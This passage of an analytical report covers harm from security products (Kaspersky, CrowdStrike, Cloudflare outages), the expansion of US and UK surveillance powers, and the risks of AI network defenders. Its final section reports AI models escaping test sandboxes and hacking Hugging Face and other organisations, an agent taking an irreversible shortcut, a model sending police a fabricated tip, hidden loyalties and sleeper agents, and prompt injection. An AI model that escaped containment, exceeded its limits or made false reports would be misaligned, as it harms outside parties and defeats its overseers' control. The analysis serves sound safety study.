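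The Commerce Department argued that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to cooperate. The company's software had administrator rights on its customers' computers, which would allow it to collect sensitive data, install malicious code or withhold an important update. The public evidence that Kaspersky had done these things is weaker than the evidence that it could, and the company complained that the ban rested on theoretical concerns.

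The best-known allegation, reported in the press in October 2017, is that Russian hackers obtained secret files from the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency, after Kaspersky's antivirus software helped them find the files. Kaspersky replied that its software had uploaded an archive from the computer because the archive contained apparent malware, and that the company deleted the secret material once an analyst recognised it. Even by Kaspersky's account, an ordinary antivirus product had copied a government's secrets from a private computer to its maker.

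The ban is reasonable if a government cannot inspect every update and would discover misuse only after the damage. But other governments can apply the same reasoning to American products, and a ban replaces one powerful vendor with another. Kaspersky's departure showed that power on a small scale when, in September 2024, its software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had told customers by email to expect a transition, but some were surprised to find a product they had never chosen.

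### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of intrusion, partly from inside the Windows kernel. New versions of the sensor go through extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike changes what the sensor does by sending small files of rules, each of which describes a pattern of suspicious activity. A part of the sensor called the content interpreter compares these rules with activity on the computer. The company classed the files as configuration data because they contain no program code.

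In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting abuse of named pipes, which are channels that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing item for five months, because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read that item. All 12 automated test cases, a stress test, and several sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had the wildcard. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* records that the sets sent in April 2024 worked as expected.

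On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position. A program called the content validator had checked the file and approved it, because it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items. On each computer that received the file, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever lay past the end of the list and tried to use it as a memory address, which was invalid. If this code had been running in user mode, Windows would have closed the sensor, but it was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed.

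The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's replacement file did not help machines that had already crashed, because the sensor loaded early in each restart and crashed them again before they could download anything. Technicians had to start these machines in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and for many encrypted disks they first had to find a separate recovery key. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were online again.

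An independent review confirmed that attackers could not have exploited the bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The fault was also not in Falcon's AI models, which CrowdStrike keeps separate from these rules. But an AI defender would have the same problem if it also relied on data that its vendor updated often and tested less than code.

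### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between many websites and their visitors, passing on legitimate requests and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists which features of a request it should consider. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

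On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to control more precisely who could run which queries. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the query that builds the feature file for its bot-detection model then began returning duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the new file exceeded the 200 for which the software had reserved memory. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software failed, and visitors to websites using it got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots also turned away people.

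The fault was hard to diagnose. The engineers were changing the database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. Many customers could not change their settings because the login page used Cloudflare's bot test, which had also failed. Errors began shortly before 11:30 UTC. The engineers stopped distributing the file at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were back at 17:06.

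The outage of 5 December began with researchers' disclosure of a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The flaw allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed (2025). Cloudflare was already blocking attempts to exploit it by 2 December (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025).

To protect more sites, Cloudflare's engineers then increased the amount of each request that the firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They introduced this change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to this second change. The engineers had disabled the test rules with a "killswitch", an emergency control for faulty rules,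 which they had never used on a rule of that type. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the next piece of code tried to read the rule's result, which did not exist. This bug had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare returned errors for customers who together accounted for 28 per cent of its web traffic.

Both outages hit customers because of protective features they had chosen to use. In December, a site behind the same older software but without Cloudflare's managed firewall rules stayed online. Designers of defensive AI often propose a remote off switch as a safeguard, and the killswitch is a warning for them. Such a switch is a privileged command that reaches every machine, so they have to test it on everything it might turn off.

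### Fast updates or staged ones?

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines first, checks that they still work, and then moves on to larger groups. This would probably have caught CrowdStrike's file at the first stage, since the file crashed machines almost at once. The drawback is that the remaining machines lack the new protection until the update reaches them.

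A rough calculation can compare the risk of a faulty update with the risk of delaying a good one. Suppose a vendor protects a million machines, and one update in 10,000 disables every machine that receives it. If the vendor sends each update to everyone immediately, it will disable an average of 100 machines per update. If releasing the update in stages over four hours would prevent nearly all of this damage, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lets attackers into fewer than about 100 additional machines, or 25 an hour. This calculation treats a crash and an intrusion as equally bad, though often they aren't. It also understates the case for staging, because a million machines failing on one morning do more harm than the same number failing over several years. For example, a hospital can send patients elsewhere when its own computers fail, but not when every hospital in the region has the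 same problem.

Most updates should wait. Few respond to an attack that is already spreading, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan published after the outages, conceded that near-instant changes to the whole network are "rarely necessary". The setting that caused the December outage only turned off an internal tool. The five-minute intrusions of 2026 barely change this, because they show how fast an attacker moves through one network. A new detection rule is urgent when many attackers adopt a new technique at once, but CISA found that the agentic frameworks mostly used existing techniques.

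Speed is worth the risk for a flaw like the one in React, but a vendor can still reduce the danger by deciding in advance how the software should respond to an update it cannot use. The software can keep the last version that worked, losing only the newest protection. If there is no such version, it can "fail open" and let traffic through without the check, or "fail closed" and block everything. An online shoe shop would probably prefer to fail open. A hospital might prefer its pharmacy database to fail closed, because otherwise an attacker who could trigger the fault could switch off the defence.

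A staged release would probably have missed the SolarWinds back door, which lay dormant for about two weeks, so the first group of machines would have looked healthy. Staging might even do harm if it delays an update that fixes a flaw an intruder could use to get in.

### Staged release and customer control since 2024

CrowdStrike repaired the immediate fault within weeks. It made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, corrected the number of inputs and added tests without wildcards for every field. It also began releasing rule files to one group of machines at a time, with a wait between groups, and gave customers a say in where and when the files arrive. A hospital can now let its office computers take new rules before those in its operating theatres. This lets the hospital limit its exposure, but its staff must decide which machines can wait, and small organisations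 may accept the default.

Cloudflare took longer to make its repairs, which it had begun planning after the November outage but had not finished when the December one occurred. In spring 2026 it announced that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, bundles changes to settings, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If the bot model received another unusable file, the software would keep using the old one. The company expects a repeat of November's fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system catches it. These are Cloudflare's own claims about its network, and it says only that "most" internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly.

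The repairs have had drawbacks. On 20 February 2026 the company had another outage when a change meant to automate a risky manual procedure went wrong. Cloudflare (2026) described that automation as part of the same programme. In some parts of the network, changes now reach non-paying customers first, so those customers act as testers for the rest. Because its own security tools had locked engineers out during the outages, Cloudflare also created emergency ways into 18 important services and made them available to more staff. This should shorten the next outage, but an intruder could impersonate any of the additional staff with emergency access.

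### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

After the CrowdStrike failure, people in the industry argued about whether Microsoft should let outside companies run code in the Windows kernel, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported. In June 2025 Microsoft announced an alternative it was building with those companies, a Windows endpoint security platform that would let their products run in user mode. RCPmag (2025) reported that selected security vendors were due to get a private preview in July, and named CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and SentinelOne among the partners. According to SecurityWeek, vendors in Microsoft's partner programme must also release updates gradually and monitor the results.

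If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode, the bad file would have crashed the sensor but left the computer working, though unprotected, which would be much better for a hospital ward. However, a preview for developers does not remove any drivers from customers' machines, and CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without the kernel entirely. Moving out of the kernel would also do little to reduce the danger of capture. A product in user mode may still be able to read files, isolate the machine and accept commands from its vendor, and attackers spread ransomware through VSA using only its ordinary functions.

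Microsoft's position will probably grow stronger. It designs the platform its competitors depend on and sells a competing product, Defender. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*, the head of a Microsoft reseller said that customers might need other vendors' tools less if Microsoft's were powerful enough. Fewer kernel drivers would make crashes less likely, but if most customers then moved to Defender, a fault or intrusion there would reach more machines than CrowdStrike's did.

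Microsoft has meanwhile been updating Defender more often and giving organisations more control over its actions. In May 2026 it began sending out improvements to Defender's intrusion detection without waiting for the monthly Windows updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reported that Microsoft started with Windows 10 and expected to finish by autumn. That year it also previewed "Selective Response Actions", which lets an organisation decide which of Defender's drastic measures may apply to its most critical systems. A hospital could let Defender isolate a receptionist's computer but never the server that controls every login. The restriction would hold against a false alarm, but it would hold against an intruder only if the account that manages Defender could not remove it.

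## How did surveillance powers granted against terrorism come to serve other ends?

Security products can harm their users when an intruder hijacks them or an update fails. Mandate expansion, the use of a power beyond the purposes for which lawmakers or owners granted it, can happen while the rightful holders stay in control and mostly obey the law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government acquired new surveillance powers to find terrorists, and a leak, several court cases and an independent review later showed how it used them. This history matters for a defensive AI because the data it would read to find intruders have many other uses.

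### Telephone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to obtain a company's business records. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. From 2006, the law required the records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation, such as one into international terrorism. The wording suggests a narrow power, such as obtaining a suspect's hotel bills.

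The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used Section 215 to obtain nearly every call record certain American telephone companies produced. Each record showed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court to approve the programme under Section 215, and the court renewed its approval about every 90 days.

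The approval depended on an unusual reading of "relevant". The government argued that the records included terrorists' calls and that analysts could find them only by searching the whole set, so the whole set was relevant. By the same logic, police looking for a burglar could demand every telephone record in the country because the burglar's records must be among them.

Congress had set up an independent agency, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), to review counterterrorism measures. In its report on the programme, PCLOB (2014) called this reading circular and unlimited in scope. The Board also found that the records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, that the law did not let the government demand new records every day, and that the law allowed only the FBI to obtain records.

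The rules for using the records were much stricter than the rules for collecting them. An analyst had to start from a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that the seed was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number within three "hops" of the seed, meaning its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 40 contacts that appeared nowhere else in the chain, three hops would reach 40 + 40² + 40³ = 65,640 numbers.

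The NSA did not always follow these rules. In early 2009 the government told the court that an automated alert system had been comparing each day's new records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, although officials had approved only about 2,000 of them. For several months the court made the NSA ask permission for each search. The Board attributed the programme's errors to its scale and technical complexity, and saw no evidence of bad faith.

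The telephone programme is an imperfect example of a counterterrorism power serving other ends, because its searches remained tied to terrorism. But the government's power did expand, from obtaining records about suspects to storing records about almost everyone.

### The 2013 disclosures and the end of the programme

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Anyone could read Section 215, but until then almost nobody outside the government knew how the court interpreted it. The court did not explain its legal reasoning in an opinion until 29 August 2013, more than seven years after it first approved the collection.

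Judges who heard both sides disagreed about whether the programme was legal. In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found it probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later another in New York found it lawful. In May 2015 the appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, but did not decide whether the constitution would allow it.

The following month, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA now needed a court order for a particular seed, and could obtain records only up to two hops away. Control was more divided because the NSA no longer held all the records it searched, but it could still gather a great many. In 2018 it received more than 434 million records, including duplicates, from orders covering 11 targets.

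Under the new arrangement, companies also sent the NSA some records it had no right to hold, so in 2018 the agency began deleting all the records it had received under the 2015 law. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

### Did the telephone records prevent attacks?

Soon after the disclosures, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that the telephone records and another programme, under Section 702, had together helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him that October, he accepted that not all of these were foiled plots and that the telephone records had been important in only one or two.

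PCLOB examined the classified evidence and concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value". It found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years, they had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

The government's best-known success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In 2020 a federal appeals court in California found that the collection had broken the law but upheld his conviction. The court also wrote that the classified record did not support officials' public claims about how much the programme had contributed to his case.

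The Board did find some benefits. The records gave investigators further leads on people they already suspected, though these mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. The records could also show that a foreign plot had no American participants, which saved time in an emergency. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* noted that two of the five members disagreed with the report's conclusions. One, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been decisive in stopping an attack. This is a reasonable way to judge a programme meant to guard against rare disasters, but it also makes the programme very hard to discredit, because supporters can always say that the disaster is still to come.

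The Board's second report, in February 2020, gave Brand's argument less support. The Board found that the replacement programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

### How Section 702 made Americans' messages searchable

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets agencies obtain the contents of communications from American companies. The target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States and expect to have foreign intelligence. The surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for choosing targets, for up to a year at a time, and the government does not need a separate court order for each target.

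A target's messages to Americans enter the database along with the rest. FBI staff may search it for a particular American's name, email address or telephone number without a warrant if they think the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The rules at first barred the NSA from making such searches, but in 2011 the court allowed them at the government's request. The public learned of this only after the Snowden disclosures.

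The database is large and growing. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up about 30 per cent from 268,590 in 2023. These figures do not show how many Americans wrote to the targets.

The FBI's own searches, by contrast, have fallen. It first reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021 and 204,090 in 2022, counting repeated searches for the same term separately. It then switched to counting each term once, as other agencies did, which reduced the totals to about 2.96 million and 119,383. About 1.9 million of the original 2021 searches came from an effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. Even without those, the older count fell from about 1.5 million to 204,090, so neither the new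 method nor that investigation fully accounts for the drop.

Under the new counting method, the count fell again to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's leaflet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* presents this as a 94 per cent reduction since 2022. The figures exclude the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which together used 7,724 terms identifying Americans to search the contents of messages in 2025.

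### Improper searches and the FBI's reforms

In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. They included searches for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's death, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, cites these cases in arguing for a warrant requirement. The searches broke the FBI's own rules, but the staff who ran them were not necessarily spying on political opponents. Many seem to have misunderstood the rules, and the analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Government lawyers later found enough evidence of foreign links for only eight of the terms used in that search.

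One cause was the design of the software. Until the summer of 2021, when employees with access to the Section 702 data searched the FBI's other records, the software searched that data too unless they excluded it. The FBI then changed the setting so that staff had to choose to include the data. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and a written reason before anyone could read what a search for an American had found. FBI officials have said that most of the improper searches happened before these changes.

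Congress wrote many of the reforms into law in April 2024. It also largely removed the FBI's authority to search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for emergencies and for discovery, in which prosecutors look for material they must give to a defendant. Discovery searches rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI explains that the number depends on what cases are before the courts. These searches can also help a defendant, so the rise is weak evidence that the FBI is returning to old habits.

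### The case for Section 702

Defenders of Section 702 have much stronger evidence of its value than there ever was for the telephone programme. In a separate review in July 2014, the Board found about 30 cases in which Section 702 information first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. The government claims that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). Officials also credit it with helping to stem the flow of fentanyl and stop ransomware attacks on infrastructure (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*).

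These claims support collecting foreigners' messages, but they are less useful for deciding whether the FBI should need a warrant to search those messages for Americans. Section 702 material can appear in a briefing every day even if none of it came from such a search. In 2023 a divided Board again found the programme valuable, but its majority found much less evidence that the searches for Americans were valuable and recommended that the surveillance court approve each one.

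Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that the government should not need another warrant to examine information it had already collected lawfully. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) also reported that intelligence officials warned that a warrant rule would endanger national security. A warrant would cause delay. If foreign hackers had listed 500 American hospitals as targets, the FBI would want to search for all 500 names that day, but it might lack the evidence of a crime that a judge would require.

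Courts have not settled whether each search needs a warrant or a recognised exception. The surveillance court has rejected that argument, but according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion and a district judge's December 2024 ruling supported it. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212 to 212 vote, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). A compromise could require a warrant for searches about suspects but not for those about victims, who would usually welcome the warning.

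A warrant also creates evidence for later reviewers. Locke Step cites the wiretap applications against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which went to a judge under another part of the same act. An inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The judge's approval had not prevented the errors, but the inspector could find them because FBI officials had set out their reasons under oath.

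### New purposes and an expired law

Some of Section 702's growth happened openly. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The government then asked the surveillance court to approve collection for this purpose. In February 2025 the court refused, because the NSA's and CIA's rules for information about Americans did not include the law's stricter standard of necessity. It approved an amended application in April. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has criticised the spread of what it calls a temporary counterterrorism authority into drugs and cyber security (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). But lawmakers voted for the drugs provision in public, and a court made the government tighten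 its rules before using it, which makes this expansion much more defensible than the secret reading of "relevant".

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. House Democrats had refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator loyal to President Trump, was acting head of the intelligence agencies. Some Democrats who had previously supported the law did not trust him with the same powers. Some Republicans, meanwhile, wanted a warrant requirement.

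Collection has continued nonetheless. Existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court reportedly gave a year's approval in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent.

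In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal, because companies might stop cooperating. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but on 4 December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described both that plan and the warrant rule as unresolved. More than 25 civil liberties groups opposed using the defence bill, and Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argued that reformers would have more influence in the next Congress.

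### Delayed-notice search warrants

Police who search a house normally leave a copy of the warrant, so the occupant soon learns of the search. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets a judge delay this notice if giving it immediately might endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. Since 2006 the usual limit on the delay has been 30 days, and judges can extend it.

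The government promoted the Patriot Act as a response to terrorism, but investigators have used its delayed-notice warrants mostly in drug cases. According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, they made 3,970 requests for these warrants and extensions in the year to September 2010, of which 37 (0.9 per cent) concerned terrorism. Three years later they made 11,129 requests, of which 51 (less than 0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs.

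The law's wording allowed all of this. Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime, and some appeals courts had allowed delayed notice before 2001. A judge also has to find probable cause for each search, which gives the occupant more protection than an American has when an FBI analyst types their name into the Section 702 database. The figures therefore give little reason to think that police broke the rules, but they are good evidence that when a law's text covers ordinary crime, its original justification is a poor guide to how officials will use it. Section 213 has no expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider the gap between its justification and its use.

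### British councils and a school catchment area

In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies. It covered the prevention of crime and disorder as well as terrorism, though newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. The government gave local councils some of the Act's powers, and councils used them to watch people they suspected of littering or letting their dogs foul the pavement.

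In 2008 Poole Borough Council spent about three weeks secretly watching Jenny Paton, her partner and their children to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully because the surveillance was neither necessary nor for a purpose the act allowed.

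Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for such surveillance. They can use it only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. Littering falls below that threshold, so councils could not use such surveillance against it even if magistrates approved every request.

### Broad wording, secrecy and cheap searches

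Delayed-notice warrants and the councils' powers expanded mainly because the laws were broadly worded. The text already covered drug dealers and, in Britain, minor disorder, so nobody had to reinterpret it. Lawmakers can narrow such a power by naming the offences or purposes it serves, as the British reform did, but a list written after one kind of attack may exclude the next. If a hospital limited the use of its security logs to "malware", for instance, its staff might be unable to use them against an intruder who had stolen a password.

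With Section 215, the secrecy of the interpretation mattered more than the wording. "Relevant" is an ordinary legal word, and most judges would have applied it to records about particular people. Defenders answer that Congress and the courts authorised the programme. The surveillance court approved it repeatedly, and Congress twice postponed Section 215's expiry while it was running. PCLOB replied that extending a statute cannot give it a meaning that contradicts its plain words, and that voters cannot hold their representatives responsible for an interpretation they are not allowed to see. Analysts could reasonably rely on a judge's order, but their good faith does not show that the public had consented to the programme.

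Section 702 shows how easy it is to reuse data. Sending officers to watch a house for three weeks takes staff and money, so even a council with loose rules can do it only occasionally. Searching an existing database takes seconds, and the FBI's default setting meant that staff could do it without deciding to. The searches fell sharply after the FBI changed that setting and added approvals, while the number of foreign targets continued to rise. The FBI made these reforms together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the results suggest that an agency can greatly reduce secondary uses without giving up the original collection.

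The FBI made those changes to its own system, however, and could relax the ones that Congress did not write into law. A hospital's management could likewise relax its own limits on a defensive AI that recorded staff messages for 30 days to trace intrusions. It might at first require a reason for every search, then drop the requirement because it slowed an inquiry into missing drugs. If the system deleted harmless messages after a day, a later manager could not search them, but an investigator who discovered an intrusion in its second week could not search them either.

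## What changes when an AI model holds the defensive authority?

The American surveillance programmes after 2001 needed analysts, lawyers and technicians, and one insider, Edward Snowden, exposed the telephone programme. If a hospital replaces its security staff with an AI model, its managers can search the nurses' messages without the help of an analyst who might object. The model may also go beyond its task, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. A model that is good at protecting networks is also likely to be good at breaking into them.

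### Loyalty to whoever is in charge

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to carry out their decisions, so both can refuse. AI that could do this work would remove that restraint if its makers built it to obey one leader. The paper argues that some makers might do so because leaders can use their authority to demand obedient systems, designers will struggle to specify what a system should do when an order may be illegal, and a war or pandemic could rush a system into use with little scrutiny.

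Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts, and its main concern is robot soldiers. A system that can only isolate computers cannot surround a parliament, but its obedience to one leader becomes dangerous at a much lower level of ability, because its owners have already given it the means to act. A prime minister could order a national system to cut off the election commission or a newspaper, citing an intrusion. If technicians had to carry out that order, one of them might refuse or call a journalist. Forethought also points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. Controlling the army's communications for one night might have the same effect.

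Human staff are an unreliable check, though. NSA employees collected call records for years before Snowden's leak, and FBI employees ran the improper Section 702 searches.

Forethought wants military AI systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. A hospital's model could likewise refuse to search for whoever spoke to a newspaper. It would have to distinguish that search from a legitimate search for a stolen password. A manager who controlled the model's settings might also be able to remove the refusal.

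Leaking is even harder to hand over to software. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. A hospital would not want its defensive AI to report managers to the police on fabricated evidence. An outside auditor's log is a safer substitute for an employee who leaks, because exposing misconduct then doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

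### Secret loyalties

A model could also be loyal to someone without its users knowing. In Forethought's main example, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until governments and armies are using models that have it. In 2025 Forethought judged that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover. But it also cited "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, as evidence that better concealment is possible.

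A defensive model with a much simpler hidden loyalty than those in these scenarios would still be useful to a spy. It would only have to overlook one party's intrusions, and testers who attacked it in other ways would see it perform well. SolarWinds' customers had a similar difficulty detecting a back door that arrived inside a genuine update.

Forethought recommends auditing the model, its training data and its training code. A hospital cannot do this itself and would have to trust an auditor, who might have weaker AI than the company being audited or too little access to the model. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A second company's model could then check what the first company's model had dismissed, which would help unless both missed the same things.

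### The breakouts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computers. It had left off the safeguards that restrict the models in normal use, to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in an environment isolated from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) adds that the models found and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they attacked Hugging Face to help them complete the test.

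Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, and the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the outside review did not cover those earlier months.

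Other developers had similar failures. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) named Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. A TechRadar article counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that these three companies and OpenAI had disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, such as the Australian government's Medicare portal. The article puts the true number above 80, but this is a personal tally by an executive whose company sells security.

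Some of the cases are weaker evidence than others that models disregard their limits. In Anthropic's, a misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company after being told it is in a simulation is acting on false information, and much of the blame belongs to the testers.

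All of these incidents happened in tests or training runs, and none involved a model defending a network. In the Hugging Face case, the model's assignment included attacking, and its safeguards were reduced. Without a count of runs, nobody can use the incidents to estimate how often a hospital's defender would exceed its limits. They do show that a model can get past a barrier that specialists built to contain it, and that it may do so while working on a task they gave it. A written instruction to stay within the hospital's network is therefore weak protection if the model's account can reach other networks.

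The UK AI Security Institute instructed GPT-6 Astra to take over a simulated company network, and it did so in every completed run. This result helps estimate how much damage a model could do if it departed from its assigned task, but not how likely that is to happen.

Unwanted shortcuts also occur outside tests. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and could not reverse the change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives a hypothetical example more relevant to defence, in which an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, if the hospital judged its defender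 by the number of infections, the defender might isolate every suspect machine.

### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, expect it to find gaps in its containment, and keep logs and monitors out of its reach. After a serious breakout, they advise developers to shut the agent down, pause similar agents, and restart only after confirming that containment works.

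Johnson reported that the agencies also cautioned against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

These practices may also apply to organisations that only use agents, but pausing is much riskier for a defender. A laboratory that pauses every copy of a model loses research time, but a hospital that did so during an attack would lose its defence. An intruder could exploit this, much like a remote off switch, by provoking one copy into misbehaving so that the hospital paused them all. The hospital would need simpler protection that worked without the model, such as fixed rules about which machines may connect to the pharmacy database.

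### Reading what attackers write

An AI defender has to examine suspicious emails, files and traces of intruders' activity, and attackers can choose much of what these contain. If the defender is a large language model, it also receives its instructions as text, and it does not reliably distinguish them from the material it is examining. An attacker can therefore change what the model does by planting text that resembles an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

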